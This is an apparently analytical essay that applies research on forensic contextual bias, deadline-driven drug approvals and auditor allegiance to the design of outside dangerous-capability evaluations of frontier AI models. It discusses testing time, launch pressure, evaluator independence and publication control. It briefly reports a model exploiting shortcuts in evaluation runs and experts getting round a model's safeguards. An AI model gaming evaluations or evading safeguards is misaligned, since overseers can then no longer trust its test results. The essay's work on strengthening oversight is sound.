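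In another task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the robber, but were no more likely to pick those faces out as the culprit. Context can therefore change how evidence looks to someone without changing their conclusion. The participants were not very attentive, since only 14% made fewer than two errors on a six-item check at the end. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that this inattention weakened the effects. It might also explain why the man with a perfect alibi attracted any suspicion.

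In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), the context was another person's verdict, which was sometimes right. Each of 195 people watched 36 short videos of someone walking down a corridor. After each video, they read that a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, had matched it to the photograph they were about to see, had not matched it, or had not looked at it. They then gave their own answer. The table converts the average scores into percentages of correct answers.

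| The super-recogniser's supposed verdict | Photograph shows the same person | Photograph shows someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 84% | 76% |
| None given | 82% | 79% |
| No match | 76% | 83% |

People did best when the supposed expert was right and worst when the expert was wrong, though some of the differences from having no verdict were not statistically significant. The verdicts were right only half the time, so on average they didn't help. Real colleagues are usually right more often. If people reacted the same way to a colleague who was right 90% of the time, the table's percentages imply they would get about 83% of answers right, compared with 80% or 81% on their own. They would do as well with a colleague's verdict as without it if the colleague were right a little under two thirds of the time.

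This gives some support to the critics who want examiners to use helpful context. But the gain comes from the colleague's knowledge, and when the colleague is wrong, people do worse than they would alone.

### Twenty-nine studies and their critics

Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed this research in *Cognitive bias research in forensic science* (2019). They found 29 studies covering 14 disciplines, according to a summary by the organisation's researchers for CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics. One tested whether the clothes found with a skeleton affected an anthropologist's judgment of its sex from the bones. Most of the studies tested forensic practitioners or trainees, and 11 concerned fingerprints.

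Among the studies with practitioners or trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in 9 of the 11 that examined it. Knowledge of an earlier verdict influenced conclusions in all 4 studies that examined it. How examiners received comparison samples, for instance a single suspect's hair instead of a set from several people, also influenced conclusions in all 4 studies that examined it.

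These counts show that the effect has turned up repeatedly and in different fields, but they don't measure its size, since an experiment on five examiners counts as much as one on a hundred. Studies that found no effect may also be less likely to be published. Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to be useful, and complained of small samples, misused statistical tests and missing information about how researchers had assigned people to groups.

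In *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Curley, Munro and colleagues take these complaints further, arguing that most experiments lack the tools and routines of real casework and so reveal little about how often context misleads examiners at work. They also collect results that don't fit the usual view that context biases examiners. Kerstholt and colleagues found that context made no difference to shoe print examinations or to judgments about whether a particular gun had fired a bullet. When the same group looked at real firearms cases, they expected the first examiner to be more biased than the second, because the first had heard more about the case. Instead, the second examiner was more likely to conclude that the gun had fired the bullets.

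In an experiment by Searston and colleagues, people declared more matches when the crime was serious, but their overall accuracy stayed the same. Curley, Munro and colleagues find this reassuring and infer that context does not necessarily lead to error. But overall accuracy can also stay the same when people require less evidence to declare a match, and a reported match would then be weaker evidence in a murder case than in a burglary.

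Context seems to have less influence when the evidence is clear. Stewart and Kukucka cite studies in which context affected judgments of difficult fingerprints more than easy ones, distorted bite marks more than pristine ones, and inconclusive lie detector charts more than conclusive ones. Dror and Hampikian likewise expected context to matter little for a DNA profile from a single person. In the experiment with the corridor videos, the supposed expert's verdict influenced people who saw blurry footage somewhat more, but not by enough to rule out chance.

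### Does experience protect people?

Studies disagree on whether skilled examiners are less susceptible to contextual bias than novices. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim found that context influenced novices more than fingerprint experts, and that the novices made 46 errors and the experts 4, according to Curley, Munro and colleagues. Van den Eeden and colleagues (2019) found that context had the same effect on experienced crime scene investigators as on students, according to Stewart and Kukucka.

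*The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material* (Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues, 2024) tested whether case information affects how expert fingerprint examiners and students compare fingerprints and footwear marks. Withholding the information, or redacting only the irrelevant parts, made no difference to either group's judgments. The experts were better than the students at comparing fingerprints but no better at footwear marks, so their skill did not carry over even to a fairly similar task.

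Pena and colleagues sensibly take this as a reason for caution about experiments that use students. It is also a reason not to promise too much from redaction, since a laboratory that hides case details shouldn't assume that its verdicts will change. Context could still bias examiners, because case details that fail to sway anyone in one experiment may be milder than those an examiner hears at work.

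Dror, who has worked on many of these experiments, thinks that experience can even make bias worse. Experts are fast partly because they know what to expect and where to look, and those expectations can lead them to miss what doesn't fit. The argument is plausible, but it remains a hypothesis because the comparisons have produced conflicting results. Experts can still be susceptible to bias even if they make far fewer mistakes than novices.

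### The dispute over pathologists

It is fairly easy to say which facts are irrelevant to a fingerprint examiner, but much harder for a forensic pathologist. Forensic pathologists examine bodies to determine the cause of death, such as a head injury, and often the manner, meaning whether it was natural, an accident, suicide or homicide. A fall and a push can leave the same injury, so a pathologist who knows nothing about the circumstances may be unable to tell an accident from a homicide.

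Dror accepts that pathologists can't avoid learning some things about the dead person, but objects that they usually hear the police's account before they start the autopsy. If the police wrongly describe a suicide as a homicide, the pathologist begins with the same mistake. Past cases can also create expectations. A pathologist who has seen many children killed by their mother's boyfriend may be more likely to call a new death a homicide if a boyfriend was looking after the child, even when the medical findings are identical to those in an accident. A pathologist may be less likely to call a death in police custody a homicide, since calling it natural or undetermined often avoids a full investigation.

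Part of this disagreement is about the pathologist's job. If pathologists only report what the injuries show, who was looking after a child is irrelevant, but it is harder to ask them to ignore the circumstances if they have to say whether the death was homicide. Dror suggests a compromise in which a pathologist reads X-rays or scans without knowing the person's race and says whether the injuries are consistent with a fall. That would keep some of the medical evidence separate without leaving the final conclusion to someone who knows only part of the case.

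The argument over contextual bias has gone on for years. Dror and three colleagues stated their position in the title of a 2018 article, *No one is immune to contextual bias—Not even forensic pathologists*. In *Forensic science's identity crisis*, the journalist Laura Spinney (2025) writes that the field is now divided over when context becomes bias.

### The bias blind spot

Examiners could correct for bias if they noticed it, but most people are much better at seeing bias in others than in themselves, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Kukucka, Kassin, Zapf and Dror (2017) surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries to look for it. According to Curley, Munro and colleagues, the examiners were most willing to see bias in other forensic disciplines, less willing to see it in their own, and least willing to accept that it might affect their own judgments.

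A survey can't show which of these examiners were biased, and some may have been right to trust themselves. But they can't all be less biased than their colleagues. The pattern suggests that a laboratory will learn little by asking its examiners whether something they heard affected their verdict.

Some leading figures in the profession had been overconfident. In 2003, a few months before the Mayfield error, the head of the FBI's fingerprint unit said on television that the probability of error was 0%, according to *Certainty & Uncertainty in Reporting Fingerprint Evidence*. In a presentation to the National Academy of Sciences, Dror quoted a letter in which the head of the Fingerprint Society called examiners who might be susceptible to bias "immature" and "incapable", and suggested they look for work in Disneyland.

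The insult rests on the idea that bias is a failure of character or competence, which a good examiner can overcome by trying. Dror calls this a fallacy. Expectations automatically guide what people notice, so examiners may already have missed some of the evidence by the time they consciously weigh it. Trying hard not to think about something can also make it more prominent. Forensic reformers therefore prefer to control what examiners know rather than ask them to disregard it. Dror's explanation also means that an examiner can be biased without being dishonest, which may make such controls easier to accept.

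### How one verdict feeds the next

A justice system has several stages at which someone could catch an error. Suppose each of three examiners has a 10% chance of making the same mistake. If they work independently, all three will make it in 1 case out of 1,000. If the other two follow the first, all three will make it in 1 case out of 10, though the laboratory will still have three signatures.

Dror describes two ways such checks lose their independence. In one, a bias cascade, the same irrelevant fact reaches several people. A crime scene investigator who hears that a suspect has a criminal record might look for different samples as a result, then mention the record to the fingerprint examiner. Dror cites research in which more than 40% of formal requests for fingerprint examination included the suspect's criminal history.

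In a bias snowball, each person passes on the bias they received and adds a biased conclusion of their own. A DNA analyst hears that a witness has identified the suspect, and leans towards a match. The fingerprint examiner then hears about both the witness and the DNA, which gives them two reasons to expect a match, although the DNA conclusion was partly based on the witness's identification. Sometimes the influence runs backwards, as when prosecutors ask an expert to reconsider a conclusion or reword a report to strengthen the case.

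The Mayfield case had some of these features. The unit chief relied on two colleagues, one of whom had known the other's verdict, and the investigation that followed their match turned up facts that made the examiners less willing to question it. But the Inspector General could not establish that the verifier had been influenced, so even in this case one step is unproven. Dror acknowledges that researchers have mostly studied each stage by itself. They have good evidence that an earlier verdict can influence the next examiner, but they have largely inferred from such results that bias keeps growing as a case moves through the system.

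### How firm the findings are

Researchers can't easily tell from casework how often any of this happens, because a mistaken fingerprint match usually looks just like a correct one. The FBI discovered its mistake about Mayfield only because another country's police had the same print and kept looking. Experiments avoid this problem by using prints or faces whose source the researchers know, but the tasks are less like real casework.

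The experiments show that qualified examiners can reach different conclusions about the same evidence because of irrelevant information they have heard. This effect is best supported for ambiguous evidence and for examiners who know of an earlier verdict. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often it changes verdicts in real laboratories, and the 17% from six fingerprint examiners should not be used as one. It is also unclear whether experience makes examiners less susceptible, or whether removing irrelevant details always makes a measurable difference.

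## Deadlines

Most of the forensic experiments varied what examiners knew but not how long they had to work. A release date can affect both. It limits the time evaluators have to find a dangerous capability, and evaluators who know the date also know which answer is convenient, because a "crossed" verdict a few days before launch would disrupt everyone's plans.

These effects need different remedies. If evaluators have only a week to test, hiding the release date from them does not make the testing more thorough. Guaranteeing them a month gives them enough time to find the capability, but they still have a reason to explain it away if they know the release date.

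### Why short tests make models look safer

A lack of time mostly leads testers to underestimate what a model can do. They need to see the model do something dangerous to show that it can, so if time runs out first, they may wrongly report that it can't. Elicitation is slow, because testers have to notice what is holding the model back, fix it and run the test again.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. More time can also correct false alarms, as when METR's reviewers noticed that GPT-5.4 had exploited shortcuts in some of its successful runs, but evaluators who miss a capability have no suspicious result to check.

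Suppose one model in five has a dangerous capability. When a model has it, testers have a 5% chance of finding it on each working day, and they never report a false positive. Evaluators who know the launch is close explain away a quarter of these discoveries, while evaluators who don't know the date accept them all.

| Working days of testing | Chance that testers miss the capability | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous, date hidden | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous, date known |
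|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 16% | 17% |
| 10 | 60% | 13% | 15% |
| 20 | 36% | 8% | 11% |
| 40 | 13% | 3% | 8% |

The model had a 20% chance of being dangerous before testing, and five days without a discovery barely lower it. Hiding the date hardly helps after so short a test, because the testers have found almost nothing that could be explained away. After 40 days, hiding the date cuts the chance that a cleared model is dangerous from 8% to 3%. In this example, a company that allows only a few days would gain much more by extending the tests than by hiding the date. Real testing is less regular, since testers find easy things early and may need a new method to find the rest, but shielding can still only protect discoveries that evaluators have had time to make.

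### How long outside evaluators have had

According to TechBriefly (2025), people who tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 said they had six months and discovered some concerning capabilities only after two months. If so, a one-week test would have missed them.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers were getting just days to evaluate OpenAI's newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester from the report, who thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved. Sources blamed competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests, which involve retraining a model on specialised data, only on older and less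 capable models.

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, and that no common standard required it to retrain models for these tests. Automation is a good answer for tests that software can run and mark, but it helps less when experts probe a model by hand.

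METR had more than a few days with o3, one of the models in the newspaper's report. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that METR's work took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took "only three weeks". The figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. According to OpenAI's summary, METR thought tests of a fully trained model could support only limited assurances about safety, and suggested also testing models during development. This would let evaluators start earlier without delaying the launch.

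METR's remark about three weeks comes from a list of testing periods in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The blogger miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked the results. The table shows some of the entries. SecureBio, in the last row, tests models' biological abilities.

| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Reported testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
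| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
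| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Testing times in this period varied a lot and did not fall steadily. The list may not be representative, because it leaves out models for which nobody published a duration. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, because OpenAI's system card for that model reports when the company began recruiting outside experts, about seven months before launch, but not how long they had access. And a large team with good software can do more in a week than a small one can in a month.

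Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that tests models for deception, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. By declining, Apollo avoided reporting a danger as absent just because a short test hadn't found it, but Anthropic released the model without its assessment.

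The list ends in April 2026. It is unclear whether outside evaluators had more or less time with models from the second half of the year, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives terms for outside assessors on confidentiality, access and payment, but no minimum testing period.

A company can move a release date if it finds something worrying, so the date is less fixed than it may look to an evaluator. OpenAI delayed Astra because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to The Next Web (2026). When OpenAI released the model in September, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classed Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

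### Drug approvals before a deadline

The closest natural experiment comes from US drug regulation, where Congress introduced review deadlines. Under a 1992 law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to review nine in ten new drugs on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees from drug companies. The deadline was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others. Congress cut the 12-month deadline to 10 months in 1997.

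An article by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) set off a debate among political scientists and FDA officials. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) then analysed data covering a longer period and found that approvals clustered just before the deadlines. If a priority drug was still under review, the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. There was no such peak before the law that set the deadlines.

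Carpenter and colleagues tested whether the rushed approvals were worse, using 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later getting a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, and 6.9 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had more safety alerts. Companies were more likely to discontinue some forms of these drugs too, but this difference was not statistically significant.

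These figures don't prove that haste caused the problems, since nobody assigned approval dates at random. Drugs approved just before the deadline might have been more doubtful to begin with. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing them with drugs the FDA had approved after similarly long reviews before the deadlines existed, and report that the results support their main finding. Safety withdrawals are also rare, so the figure of 6.9 is probably imprecise.

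Even if haste was to blame, the study can't show whether the problem was a shortage of time or knowledge of the date, because the reviewers had both. The law required a decision by the deadline, not an approval, so the date alone did not make approval more convenient than rejection. Carpenter and colleagues also examined records of the FDA's advisory committees, which suggested that deadlines may have cut short the final discussions and work on communicating risks. That points more towards a shortage of time.

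Regulators also rush towards dates that no rule requires them to meet. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li report on drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. Nearly 19% of the approvals came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including deaths, even after the researchers adjusted for the type of disease and the year. They found no sign that the December drugs were more complicated, or that companies had timed their applications to get an easier review.

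Their explanation is that reviewers want to finish pending applications before the next period starts. This would explain the rush but not the tendency to approve, since rejecting an application also finishes it. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggest that reviewers lean towards approval because anyone can count approvals immediately, while the harm from a bad drug may take years to appear. Industry and patient groups also usually press for approval. Evaluators at an AI company may face a similar imbalance, because colleagues notice a delayed launch at once but may not learn of a missed danger until much later.

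If the explanation is right, a known launch date can lead evaluators to shorten their work even when nobody has told them to finish by then. Hiding the date might therefore give them more time, as well as conceal which answer is convenient. It would not stop them from rushing to finish before other dates, such as Christmas.

Cohen, Gurun and Li roughly estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They could not measure how many patients benefited from getting drugs sooner, so they don't conclude that faster approval was harmful overall. If regulators were generally too cautious, some haste might have helped. They still see no reason to apply a looser standard only to drugs that happen to come up at the end of the year, and suggest that regulators spread approvals more evenly or re-review some of those made in busy periods.

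### Rules on minimum testing time

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as "appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, treats the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. None of the testing times in the table above is that long, though some of those tests predate the Code. METR came close with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release, but it delivered preliminary results after about three weeks.

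The Code's word "most" allows some shorter tests, which may be reasonable for a minor update. Charnock and colleagues describe three aspects of access: time, access to the model, which ranges from asking it questions to examining and retraining its internals, and information about the model, such as its training data and the company's own test results. Even with four weeks, evaluators who can only ask questions may miss a capability that retraining would reveal. Those with full access may need the four weeks to use it.

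Charnock and colleagues assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so that more days mean more hours of expert work. A rule that only sets a minimum number of days does not guarantee those hours, because a company could meet it with a very small team. They also note that longer tests take up the company's staff and can delay a release.

The model may also change so much during the four weeks that the results no longer apply to the version the company releases. The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a way around the model's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Transformer does not attribute this to a lack of time. Still, a minimum period would offer little protection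 if a company could make large changes on the last day, so evaluators would need some of that time with the final version.

A standard period would also make the launch date easier to hide. Evaluators who get three weeks with one model and three days with the next can guess that the second launch is close. If they always get 20 business days, they can infer only that the company doesn't plan to launch before the test ends.

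## Pay, allegiance and control over publication

An evaluator who has plenty of time and doesn't know the launch date still knows which company built the model, and that alone might affect the verdict. Psychologists use the term "allegiance" for experts' tendency to reach conclusions that favour whoever hired them. Unlike contextual bias, allegiance can persist when the file contains no biasing information and the expert knows nothing else about the case except who is paying.

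The remedies therefore lie in who chooses the evaluators, who pays them, and who decides what they may publish.

### The same files for two employers

Opposing experts in court often disagree, which could be because being hired sways them or because lawyers choose experts who already lean their way. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ruled out the second explanation by assigning experts to sides at random. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the risk posed by sex offenders, and deceived them into believing they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. All of them scored the same case files after a brief meeting with a lawyer who claimed to represent their side.

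The experts used two standard instruments. The Static-99R has ten items, most of which come straight from the records, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions. For the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, experts rate 20 traits, including glibness and lack of remorse, which requires much more judgment.

Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores than those who thought the defence had. The gap varied from file to file, and was at most about 0.85 standard deviations on the psychopathy checklist and about 0.4 on the Static-99R. If scores follow bell curves, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 61% for a gap of 0.4 and 50% if there were no allegiance effect.

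The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's experts scored too low, or both. The lawyers also described the case from their own side's view, so the experts knew which side had hired them and had a hint about the answer it wanted. Real clients give such hints too, and they can offer years of further work, whereas the researchers offered a day's pay.

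If AI evaluators respond in the same way, allegiance should matter least for benchmarks scored by computer and most for overall assessments of mixed evidence, which Anthropic now relies on. It would also be harder to notice than in court, where a judge can see the two sides' experts disagree, because an AI company's evaluators usually all work with that company.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

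The best evidence on remedies comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed these rules for about half of 473 factories, selected at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians then did back-checks, measuring the same pollution again at a random sample of factories.

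Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

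The trial can't show which measure made the difference, because factories in the new system got all the measures at once. Random assignment alone might have been enough if auditors had been lying to keep their clients, as might back-checks if they had been lying because nobody checked their work. The fixed fee was also meant to cover the cost of a proper audit, which the market price often didn't, and in the second year the researchers paid auditors more for accurate readings. Separating these effects would take a trial that tested each measure on its own.

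The auditors' behaviour also looks more like deliberate fraud than the bias that Murrie and colleagues found. No comparable behaviour has come to light among AI evaluators, so an 80% improvement is far too much to expect from the same reforms.

The reforms would also be harder to copy. Random assignment needs a pool of interchangeable evaluators, but only a few groups have the skills to test frontier models, and they specialise. A second team could back-check a benchmark by running it again. But if the question is whether a model can do the work of a world-leading specialist, there is no known correct answer, so the second team could only compare the first team's verdict with its own opinion.

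### What evaluators stand to lose

Staff evaluators may own shares in the company whose model they judge. If an evaluator holds shares worth $1 million, and a "crossed" verdict would delay a launch and cut the company's value by 3%, the verdict would cost that evaluator $30,000. Executives usually hold far more, so the conflict is greatest for the people who approve the judgment. It is also becoming more pressing at Anthropic, which was planning to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report.

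Good intentions may not protect these employees from bias. Many took the job because they worry about dangerous AI, and some might gladly give up $30,000 to prevent a disaster, but the experts in Murrie's experiment presumably meant to be fair too. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as a condition of independence that outside evaluators "shouldn't hold equity" in the company they assess. The same reasoning applies to the company's own risk experts.

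METR has gone further than most outside groups to avoid taking AI companies' money. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free use of them. IT之家 reports that it also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff, and gets its funding from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

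Evaluators need AI companies' cooperation, whoever pays their salaries. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that AI developers largely control what evaluators assess, who does the work and what becomes public. An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can't do its main job.

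Personal ties may also matter. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank has no power to remove its examiners.

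Social ties are harder to judge. Few people understand frontier models well enough to test them, and most of those who do will know someone at a leading company. A rule excluding everyone with such ties might leave only evaluators who are independent but easy to mislead.

These relationships can be mixed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is one of four outside groups in OpenAI's new programme, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

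### Vetoes, redactions and delays

A company that controls publication can keep an evaluator's findings from the public without influencing the evaluator's judgment. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in spring 2026, Anthropic could remove sensitive information and had a general right to veto publication, according to the appendix of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic used neither power, even though the review found the company's evidence inadequate.

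A veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published review is honest. Suppose a company invites ten reviews, four are critical, and it blocks two of those. Readers then see two critical reviews out of eight, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. Anthropic reduced this risk by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared.

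An evaluator might also soften a draft in advance to avoid a veto. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. It then wrote and published two reviews, one of the risk report as it stood and one that took account of corrections Anthropic was expected to make. Readers can compare them to see which criticisms METR dropped. Other evaluators could adopt this protection with little effort.

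In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over publication for a team of six METR staff, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say whether it thinks the redactions are justified. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

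OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to publicly explain the limits of Apollo's work is an essential part of the deal. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

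| Evaluator and company | What the company can keep out of the report | What it can redact | What the evaluator may say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, spring 2026 | The whole report | Sensitive information | Whether there were any |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Nothing beyond redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Whether they were justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Remarks by staff, unless OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish the facts itself | Confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | How they affect the conclusions |
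| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether they made a meaningful difference to the conclusions |

Under the rule on staff remarks, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a test stopped early, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a remark, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could matter a great deal because it also gives the company a say over the kind of information that makes working inside its offices worthwhile.

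Transluce's restriction applies to the models that may most need outside scrutiny, since a company usually uses its most capable model internally before releasing it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's staff can't suppress them, but the public won't see them. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Such screening is reasonable, but a company could use it to keep out its harshest critics.

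These terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The pilots also focus on whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring works, and they don't give outsiders a role in deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

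METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's threshold for automated research by July. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, including this unwelcome one. But for this work Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories it had announced in October. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know METR's conclusion and roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR on how well the evidence supports it.

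There is good reason to delay a report that describes a security flaw attackers could use. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold is different, because the company can't patch a capability in the same way, and a delay could push the news past the launch. Executives would then make the release decision knowing the finding but without outside pressure. A fixed maximum delay would limit this risk.

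METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies as a whole, and no single launch depended on the result. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of tying it to public releases. The companies still approved which non-public facts METR could disclose.

### Standards and laws

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has tried to set common terms. Under its standard, AEF-1, an evaluator's payment must not depend on the result. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI.

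The ban on payment by result is necessary but doesn't cover repeat business. Suppose an evaluator earns a flat $500,000 for each assessment, and a "crossed" verdict lowers the chance of another contract from 90% to 70%. The verdict then costs the evaluator an average of $100,000 in future fees, although this penalty isn't written in any contract. Longer contracts that the company can't end early would help, and so would having someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

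*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that embedded evaluators assess companies continuously, with public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators should keep editorial control and say whether redactions affect their conclusions, and a company that refuses a request for access should give its reasons. To protect trade secrets, a company could physically separate evaluators from operations unrelated to their work. This would incidentally keep them away from some of the people who plan launches.

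So far companies have accepted such terms voluntarily, and they could withdraw them. An Illinois law, SB 315, will make part of the arrangement compulsory by requiring large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must check whether a developer complies with the law, including its requirements on the developer's published safety framework, but need not make a new assessment of what a model can do.

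Developers will no longer be able to avoid audits by refusing access. But under the clause a developer still hires its own auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did before the trial. Those audits were also compulsory, but they were mostly worthless until the rules for choosing, paying and checking the auditors changed. Connecticut's pilot programme, which became law in May 2026, comes a little closer to the reformed system, because the state will select up to five organisations to assess AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues also consider separating who pays for an evaluation from who carries it out, for example through a common fund.

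### Evaluators who expect danger

Evaluators who are independent of AI companies can still be biased. Some depend on donors and work with colleagues who worry about catastrophic risks. A finding of danger may bring these evaluators attention and funding, while many reassuring reports might make their work seem unnecessary. The experts in Murrie's study favoured whichever side they thought had hired them, and evaluators might favour findings of danger for the same reason.

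Experts can have such loyalties without being paid for them. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined earlier reviews and found that studies tended to favour the therapy their researchers preferred, with a moderate correlation of about 0.26. Some of this correlation may not reflect bias, since researchers have reason to prefer a therapy that works. Similarly, people who have studied dangerous AI capabilities closely may worry because of what they have seen rather than out of loyalty.

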